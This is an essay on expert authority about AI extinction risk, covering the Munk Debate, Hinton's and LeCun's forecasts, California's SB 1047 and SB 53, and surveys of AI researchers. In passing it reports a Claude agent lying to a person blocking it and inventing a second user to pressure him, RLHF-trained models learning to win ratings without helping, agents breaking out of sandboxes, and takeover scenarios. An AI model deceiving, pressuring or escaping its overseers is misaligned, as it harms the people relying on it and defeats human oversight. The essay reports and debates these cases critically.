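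The Center carefully arranged the signatories of its *Statement on AI Risk* and labelled each as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Hinton and Bengio come first, with their university titles, ahead of the three company heads. Seven of the first ten names carry the scientists' label. Amodei has it, but Altman does not. Martin Hellman, who won a Turing Award for cryptography, also lacks it, so the label marks closeness to AI rather than scientific eminence in general. This was an unusual kind of boundary work, because researchers had for years kept talk of extinction outside their field, and the organisers now used the field's most honoured members to bring it in. Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, also signed.

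The list was strong evidence that prominent researchers took extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. The sentence they signed contains no probability, date or policy, so a person who put the risk at 1 per cent and a person who put it at 50 could both sign. The Center went further in its own headline, describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the signatories had not made. The signatories also did not judge independently, so anyone who signed after seeing Hinton's and Bengio's names added less evidence than a separate opinion would have.

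### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before an audience in Toronto. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Griffiths interviewed all four beforehand.

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said that nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, before one had been built, and that nobody had yet invented the design for human-level AI. He expected engineers to build weak systems first, run them in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and improve them step by step, so human-level AI would not appear by surprise. As in 2019, he argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, now citing orangutans as his example. He also expected criminals to use AI, but thought the people opposing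 them would be far more numerous and have better AI.

LeCun said that engineers would not build AI if they could not make it safe. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars, which people considered in the 1950s and gave up as too dangerous. But countries lost very little by giving up nuclear cars, while a company or army that does without advanced AI may lose a great deal to its rivals.

Tegmark based one of his arguments on competitive pressure. Besides rogue machines and malicious users, he described a gradual route to disaster in which firms with AI managers outcompete firms without them, armies with AI generals defeat armies without them, and people are eventually neither in control nor needed. This scenario doesn't require any AI to seek power. Its plausibility depends on economics and politics, which none of the four had made a career of studying.

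Mitchell's best point was a correction to newspaper reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and lied about why. She had looked into the test and was right to stress that a person had prompted the model, suggested hiring a worker and typed everything in. She also argued that AI systems had no agency and would not soon become autonomous enough to replace people, and that society's layers of institutions protect it from sudden shocks. Her argument about agency and autonomy looks weaker now that companies sell agents that carry out long tasks with little guidance. No attack or failure on the scale in dispute has yet tested her argument about institutions.

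Support for the motion fell from 67 per cent of the audience before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023) records the three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains support wins. Nearly two-thirds of the voters still thought AI was an existential threat. The voting system had also failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, as Karl von Wendt (2023) explained in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Even if each vote had come from a separate random sample of a thousand people, a gap of three points or more would arise by chance about one time in six. The result doesn't show which side was right, and it is only weak evidence of which side persuaded more people.

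The gap between the speakers was far larger. By von Wendt's account, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at about 1 in 100 million. Tegmark's own figure was above 10 per cent, at least ten million times higher. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Tegmark and Bengio, at first reported that Bengio put existential risk at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the range referred to the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands he had asked for at a workshop.

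### Their forecasts

In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and according to the New York Times, the Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

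The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to doctors, choose which scans to do and take responsibility for the result, and Hinton's advice about training depended on a forecast of the whole job. He treated a question about uptake, which he did not know well, as one about capability, which was his field. A hospital that had followed the advice would have been short of staff. The error does not show that Hinton generally expects too much too soon, because he later decided that he had expected too little progress toward machines more intelligent than people.

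LeCun made bolder claims about what language models could not do. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everybody knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

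For a debate at New York University in March 2023 he offered a more general argument. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with this probability:

*P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ*

If *e* is 0.001, a 1,000-piece answer would be right 37 per cent of the time and a 5,000-piece answer less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun concluded that such models were doomed without a major redesign. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If a model notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001 and the 5,000-piece answer is right 61 per cent of the time. Developers have since trained models to check and correct their own work, and the models now produce correct proofs and programs far longer than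 5,000 pieces.

LeCun's third claim, which he made to Griffiths in June 2023, was that language models of this type would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that were easier to control and could reason and plan. With a year and a half left, the leading systems are still based on them. He can fairly say that he expected size alone to be insufficient, and that training models to reason was a real addition. But he expected the old design to be replaced, and the additions have made it more useful.

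His reassurance about catastrophe depended on this forecast. In the same interview he called the language models of the time "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would remain so if developers could reach human-level intelligence by enlarging them. He was unworried because he thought developers could not do this and that something safer would replace the models. Someone who agreed that the models were unsafe but rejected his forecast would have had good reason to side with Bengio.

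### What they say in 2026

LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, is no more worried than before. In an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed that year's break-ins by AI agents on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. Sandboxes were the safeguard he had counted on in 2023. He also criticised his opponents without making an argument about the risk, saying that many people in AI safety had "an agenda to push", that effective altruism was "super toxic" and that Amodei was "deluded".

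He gave more of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October. As Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24, LeCun said that AI was not intelligent enough to control humanity, that progress would come gradually in many fields, and that AI lacked an understanding of the physical world. Outside mathematics and software, he said, it merely reproduced knowledge people had already built up. That exception is large, since AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his calling them intrinsically unsafe three years earlier.

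Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he admitted he and his colleagues had assumed throughout his career that more intelligent neural networks would be a good thing. He now believes that superintelligence is closer than he ever expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He said "there are not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Like LeCun with his orangutans, Hinton is reasoning from animals, and neither man's work on neural networks bears on whether the comparison holds.

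The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. The method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Hinton and Christiano called it a temporary "band-aid", because a model that learns to earn high ratings has not necessarily learned to help. Christiano knows the method's weaknesses from working on it, so this part of his case deserves the most deference. He illustrated the problem with a Claude agent that, in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, lied to a person who was blocking it and invented a second user to pressure him.

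Christiano began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that people trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. Wells wrote under his headline that AI would probably kill most people, but Christiano had been more careful. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. He also thought an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of his listeners, which could be true even if its probability were well below half.

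A week later Christiano estimated the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. The two estimates are compatible, since an even chance over three years corresponds to a constant risk of about 21 per cent a year (1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.21). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that he cited hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI systems. Christiano wanted the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, and admitted that few people shared this view. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

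He put the chance of a year without a takeover at about 90 per cent, so if none happens by November 2027, that will do little to refute him.

### Who gains from saying what

Hinton's warnings seem to go against his interests, since they cast doubt on his life's work and came with his resignation, which is good evidence that he means them. But he was 75 and financially secure, having sold a company to Google for US$44 million, according to Startup Daily, so he risked less by speaking out than a young engineer would. Bengio is a professor, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that raises money to build safer AI, so he has an interest in donors staying worried about AI.

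LeCun has held the same opinion even though his interests have changed. At Meta he had a reason to play down the dangers of AI. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes his new company as building world models for industry, and the company stands to gain if customers and investors decide that language models are a dead end. But he was already playing down the dangers and calling language models a dead end before he founded the company, so it cannot be the source of those views.

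Sceptics disagree about what the heads of frontier labs gain from talking about extinction. Before the Munk Debate, Mitchell said that describing a product as powerful enough to destroy humanity was "great marketing". Capacity reported that in May 2026 LeCun advised people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he told Forlini that Amodei's and Altman's warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He did not quite contradict himself, because a company can profit from boasting and lose by frightening people. But if the warnings are bad for business, LeCun cannot explain them by greed and has to attribute them to delusion instead.

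Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, suspected that people warning of AI risk had ulterior motives. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that he put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. A slowdown in AI would have cost Nvidia a great deal of money. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan made a similar charge against researchers who resign in protest, telling Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that they claim to give up money but already have their stock options. He added that many of the worried young people at AI companies "aren't really engineers" and had studied philosophy or the humanities, a description that does not fit Hinton, Bengio or Christiano.

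### How far to defer

In *Who are the real AI experts?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) doubted that computer scientists were the right people to ask about AI risk. He pointed out that national security specialists study how destructive acts spread through a society, and that they had not resigned in large numbers to warn about AI. He thought that people's views depended mostly on what they already believed, and he stated his own assumptions: decentralised societies are fairly robust, the world has survived technological upheavals before, and intellectuals easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He then asked who had the expertise to judge which assumptions are more realistic.

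It was a good question, because much of the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio is about how societies behave. His evidence from the security specialists was weaker, because in 2023 few of them had studied advanced AI closely enough for their lack of alarm to mean much. Karnofsky had once read a similar silence as a sign that experts had good counterarguments, but found that most had never examined the subject.

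*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* examined the three men's records. Each had worked on neural networks for 30 to 40 years and had been right about something important when most of the field preferred other methods. But they had favoured neural networks largely because of a resemblance to the brain, which probably isn't why the networks succeed. They were no longer building the most advanced models, and like nearly everyone they had failed to foresee the progress of the previous few years. The paper concluded that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any one expert deserves less weight on AI risk than on most subjects. It therefore judged that a friend of the writer who had changed his mind because of Hinton had moved too far.

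A simple calculation supports the caution. Suppose each of the three independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether the danger is serious. Hinton and Bengio say it is, and LeCun says it isn't. One yes cancels the no, and the other multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A listener who started at 50 per cent should therefore move to 60 per cent. Since Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who read the same arguments, their agreement should move the listener somewhat less than that.

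LeCun himself has explained why a prize in computer science might not qualify anyone to answer such questions. In April 2026 he rejected Amodei's predictions of mass job losses, saying that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect work. *Dario Is Wrong*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he told the public not to let Altman, Bengio, Hinton or LeCun himself alarm them about jobs. Employment depends on how firms, workers and governments respond to a technology, and he thought AI scientists had no special knowledge of that. Whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe also depends on these groups, as well as on armies and criminals, but LeCun has never advised anyone to disregard his views on that question.

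## California's SB 1047: lawmakers choosing among experts

In 2024 Hinton and Bengio's disagreement with LeCun reached the California legislature, whose members had to vote on Senate Bill 1047 with little technical training. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. Experts argued partly about how such models behave, but much more about how developers would respond to the law and who should be held responsible for misuse.

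### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of them. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Later, it would have had to undergo a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers to the state, a protection lab staff had asked companies to provide in that June's "Right to Warn" letter. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10 per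 cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### Who spoke, and on what authority

Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill in a joint letter with Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they wrote as "some of the experts who understand these systems most". About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Those still at OpenAI were contradicting their employer, which makes self-interest an unlikely motive. But the signers did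 not all have the same expertise, since they included the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI.

The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet collection of labelled photographs helped start the deep-learning boom. LeCun and Ng also opposed the bill. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), Ng wrote that it "doesn’t reflect an understanding of how AI development works". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described a letter in which Meta also accused lawmakers of misunderstanding the technology. A privacy and policy executive signed the letter, doing boundary work on behalf of engineers without speaking as one.

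The frontier labs disagreed. Google and Meta objected, and OpenAI formally opposed the bill. Anthropic (2024) asked for amendments, got many of them, and told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. Semafor's *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill* reported that Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of lobbying to "gut" the bill. Local News Matters reported that more than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator warned that vague wording could "kill California tech". Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

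Several of the experts had interests readers might not have known about. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, a strongly partisan article, Lovely pointed out that Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill. Neither Li's article nor the politicians who relied on it mentioned this. Bengio's reply to Li included a note that Wiener's office had helped arrange it. These are reasons to check what each of them wrote, and readers could compare some of it with the bill.

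### The "kill switch" and open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and modify the model. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community", because nobody would build on software that its maker might switch off. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, answered that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control. The sceptic Gary Marcus made the same point against Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*.

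Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) traced changes in the bill's wording. A June amendment limited the requirement for copies and modified versions to those "controlled by a developer", but another line still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Li's reading was therefore possible when she published it on 6 August. Later that month legislators added the limit to the second line, after which her claim was wrong.

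The dispute was about how to read a statute. Li's work in computer vision gave her no advantage over a legislator in reading one, and probably left her at a disadvantage. Yet Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li as the scholar "viewed as California’s top AI academic and researcher", in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Pelosi relied on a credential to settle a question that a careful lawyer could have answered. Credentials also could not settle which computer scientist to believe, since Hinton and Bengio, who disagreed with Li, had Turing Awards.

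Opponents had a better objection about liability. Both sides agreed that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Bengio saw this loss of control as a reason for caution before release, and cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. Ng thought it made holding developers liable unfair, and compared them to the maker of an electric motor, who cannot stop a customer from putting it in a bomb.

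The comparison overstates the bill, which required reasonable care to prevent a few extreme harms and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. But a jury might have decided that publishing a dangerous model was careless, and companies might have stopped publishing to avoid that risk. Ng added that academics need open models to study safety, and he and Li could speak about this from experience.

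SB 1047 would not have covered any of the open models academics were downloading for research in the summer of 2024. The largest leading open model at the time, Meta's Llama 3.1, had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The bill might have covered later open models.

### How strong was the evidence of danger?

The bill's supporters mostly asked lawmakers to trust their judgment. Bengio and colleagues called the risks "probable and significant enough" to require precautions, but cited no experiments. Anthropic said its work with specialists in biological and computer security showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. Such inside knowledge gives practitioners an advantage, but Anthropic's letter contained no results that an outsider could examine.

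Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, said in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, which had found too little research to tell how much open models add to what criminals can already do with other tools. The paper is therefore better evidence that the risk is uncertain than that it is low.

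Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) later cited congressional testimony by Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", as contradicting the bill's assumptions. Bender had testified in October 2023, about four months before Wiener introduced the bill. They also cited a statistical paper on whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. That paper was little help in judging the risk, because a model could become dangerous either suddenly or gradually.

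Lofgren's strongest point was that nobody yet had standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. Anthropic largely agreed, describing safety practices as the subject of original research. It concluded that the law should let companies design their own plans and hold them responsible if the plans were poor. Lofgren wanted to wait for the science. They disagreed about what to do under uncertainty, which is a question of acceptability.

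The four professors predicted that the mistake of rejecting the bill's measures would become "even more evident within a year", which is too vague to check. Anthropic's forecast was more specific and has held up better. In May 2025, nine months after its letter, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. This is evidence of growing capability, but the assessment was again Anthropic's own, and it does not show how likely a disaster was.

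### Claims outside computer science

Much of what the experts told lawmakers was about law, business or the powers of government. The table sorts some of the main claims by the kind of knowledge needed to judge them.

| Claim | Made by | Kind of question | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot foresee every use of a model. | Li | Technical | True, but the bill required reasonable care and not perfect foresight. |
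| Reliable tests for critical harms do not exist yet. | House Science Committee Democrats | Technical | Largely true in 2024. Anthropic described the field in similar terms. |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. | Y Combinator | Legal | Misleading. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the final bill dropped that penalty. |
| Companies would leave California. | House Science Committee Democrats, OpenAI | Economic | Nobody could test it, because the bill never took effect. |
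| Weapons risks are a matter for the federal government. | OpenAI | Political | Engineers have no special standing to decide this. |

Bengio and three colleagues called the prediction that start-ups would leave California "false". They had a sensible argument, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. But none of the four was an economist, and they wrote about company behaviour as confidently as about AI, a mild case of what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. Li trespassed further when she forecast a "death knell" for academic AI in an article that also admitted academic models fell below the bill's threshold.

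OpenAI (2024) made almost no use of its technical knowledge in its letter, arguing instead that safety rules should be federal and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic drew more on its experience when it told Newsom that the paperwork was manageable for "companies like ours". But it already had the kind of safety plan the bill required, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost rivals without one.

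Anthropic also read the final text more closely than Brookings did. Brookings reported that the attorney general could now sue only when a critical harm was imminent or had already happened, but Anthropic noticed that the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom had heard from both camps. While the legislature was considering the bill, he said it was unusual for a technology's inventors to ask for regulation. In September 2024, he told a conference held by the software company Salesforce that he was weighing "demonstrable" risks against "hypothetical" ones, as Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported. He acknowledged at the same event that even AI's strongest promoters had extreme concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on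 major tech bills* (2024).

Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told KQED's *California Blinks* that many people in the state capital could not predict the bill's effects. He suggested that, after so many warnings from industry, they may have thought a veto was the safer choice. But a veto is safer only if a bad law would do more harm than no law, which was the point in dispute.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not say which experts were right. He agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was to the size threshold. He argued that it could create a "false sense of security" because small specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it would impose strict rules on large models even for basic tasks. He wanted regulation to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, but did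 not define the phrase. He never mentioned open models, which the experts had argued about most.

Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. Newsom's position was consistent, though, because a poor measure of danger can miss some dangerous models and include harmless ones. The bill let officials change the computing threshold starting in 2027 but kept the $100 million minimum, so it could never have covered a cheap model. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with far more expensive ones. The company reported spending under $6 million on computing for the training run, excluding earlier experiments.

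### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three people to help lead a new effort on AI safeguards: Li; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Newsom had questioned Li and Chayes on stage that May, Courthouse News reported. The three wrote the group's report with a larger team, mostly academics in computing, law and policy.

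The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released the final version in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, that the law protect whistleblowers and that companies report serious incidents. It considered computing power a useful threshold, but best combined with other measures. It also used evidence mostly missing from the competing letters, such as the history of tobacco and oil companies that knew about harms before the public did.

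Wiener turned several of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53. *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Newsom said a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance" and mentioned his work with Li. He signed SB 53 days later, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed $10 million for a first harmful violation involving a $100 million model.

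The working group did some things better than the letters had. Its members had months to compare evidence, answered comments on a draft and brought in people who understood law. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, signed recommendations that the bill's author, Senator Wiener, could use. His office presented SB 53 as making the companies' existing voluntary commitments binding.

The agreement is weaker evidence for mixed panels than it looks. Newsom chose the panel's leaders after vetoing SB 1047, and they included a prominent opponent of the bill but none of the professors who had written in its favour. SB 53 was also a milder law, so companies had less reason to fight it. Legislators had not been the obstacle before, since the Senate passed SB 1047 almost as easily as SB 53, which passed by 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB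 53*, 2025). The panel's advice also did not decide the contents of SB 53, since the final law requires no outside assessment.

SB 1047 would also have created a mixed panel, a nine-member board with seats for specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, the open-source community, industry and academics. The bill would have barred anyone with a financial interest in a company the board regulated from serving on it. None of the three leaders Newsom appointed was a biologist or a computer-security researcher, although biological weapons and cyberattacks were the most disputed harms.

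## What surveys of AI researchers show

The open letters about SB 1047 gave the views of people who chose to sign them. Surveys also reach researchers who would never sign one, so journalists and officials often cite them as evidence of what "the experts" think. The best-known surveys mainly cover the timing of AI progress and the risk of catastrophe.

### Experts and non-experts on the date of human-level AI

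Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed published predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. He and Sotala then compared 62 predictions they took to be by experts with 33 by non-experts.

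Expert and non-expert predictions looked almost the same. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and a slightly larger share of the others (13 of 33) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Predictions often differed by fifty years, and the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody counted as an expert on when AI would arrive. They had expected this, because people who predict such dates get almost no feedback.

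The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explained that the spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was reached, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

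Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictors' actual field. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, gives median dates calculated from an edited version of the same data.

| Group | Median date (predictions since 2000) | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
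| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People who worked on AI expected it sooner than most outsiders did. This may be because they knew more or because optimists were more likely to enter the field, so it does not show that they were better judges. AI Impacts also found, in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, that people who volunteer public predictions give earlier dates than people surveyed more randomly.

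### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought press coverage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* misrepresented his profession. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title for researchers with a long record of significant work. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", followed by a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

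According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41 per cent) replied. Asked when superintelligence would arrive, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni published the results under the headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

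In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat from AI. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. They pointed out that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They preferred an earlier survey by Bostrom of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

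Bostrom's question was more relevant, though the 15 per cent combined moderately bad outcomes with catastrophe. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but did not answer the objection to his question. His poll was reasonable evidence that eminent researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, but it did not measure how dangerous they thought it would be.

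### The surveys by Grace and colleagues

The figure newspapers quote most often, a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, comes from a series of surveys that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the last two. For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to everyone they could find who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents.

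Most respondents saw only some of the questions, and Grace and colleagues randomly varied the wording to see how much it affected the answers. It greatly affected forecasts of when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance for particular years, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away. The forecast for both groups combined was 2047.

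A second group, asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave 2116 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That is almost 70 years after the first group's date for tasks, although an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Respondents also expected machines to beat people at every task slightly before a machine solved one famous open problem in mathematics. The essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* takes the gap between tasks and occupations as a sign that most AI researchers have no clear and consistent predictions. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, which supports this interpretation because the groups should have held much the same views before they read the questions.

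Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in four ways in 2023:

| Question | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| If machines that can do every task are built, how likely is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction? | 5% | 38% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 47% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause this? | 10% | 51% |
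| How likely are AI advances to cause it within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate for extinction from loss of control of AI was 10 per cent, twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The underlying difference is smaller than it looks, because people answer in round numbers and a few of them moving from 5 to 10 can double a median. Means are also misleading here, because a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean for the general question to 16.2 per cent.

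The answers about catastrophe were fairly stable across the four questions, but this does not make them accurate. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment on college graduates in which adding examples of very unlikely events changed estimates of AI risk by a factor of nearly a million. They suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed.

Experience made little difference to the answers. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent in both universities and industry. Among people who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. The median estimate for extinction was 9 per cent among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it.

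Most respondents did not regard themselves as alarmed. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55 per cent said people's concerns about AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. All these views are consistent with putting the chance of extinction at 5 per cent.

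### Milestones that came early

The surveys also asked about specific abilities, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In these cases AI arrived before the date to which respondents had given an even chance:

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 (2016 survey) | Chatbots could do this by 2023. |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | Early 2030s (2023 survey) | In November 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best student had scored 90. |
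| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | Early 2030s (2023 survey) | In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems found and patched real flaws. |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2050 (2023 survey) | Anthropic models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the result behind Aaronson's joke about stochastic parrots. |

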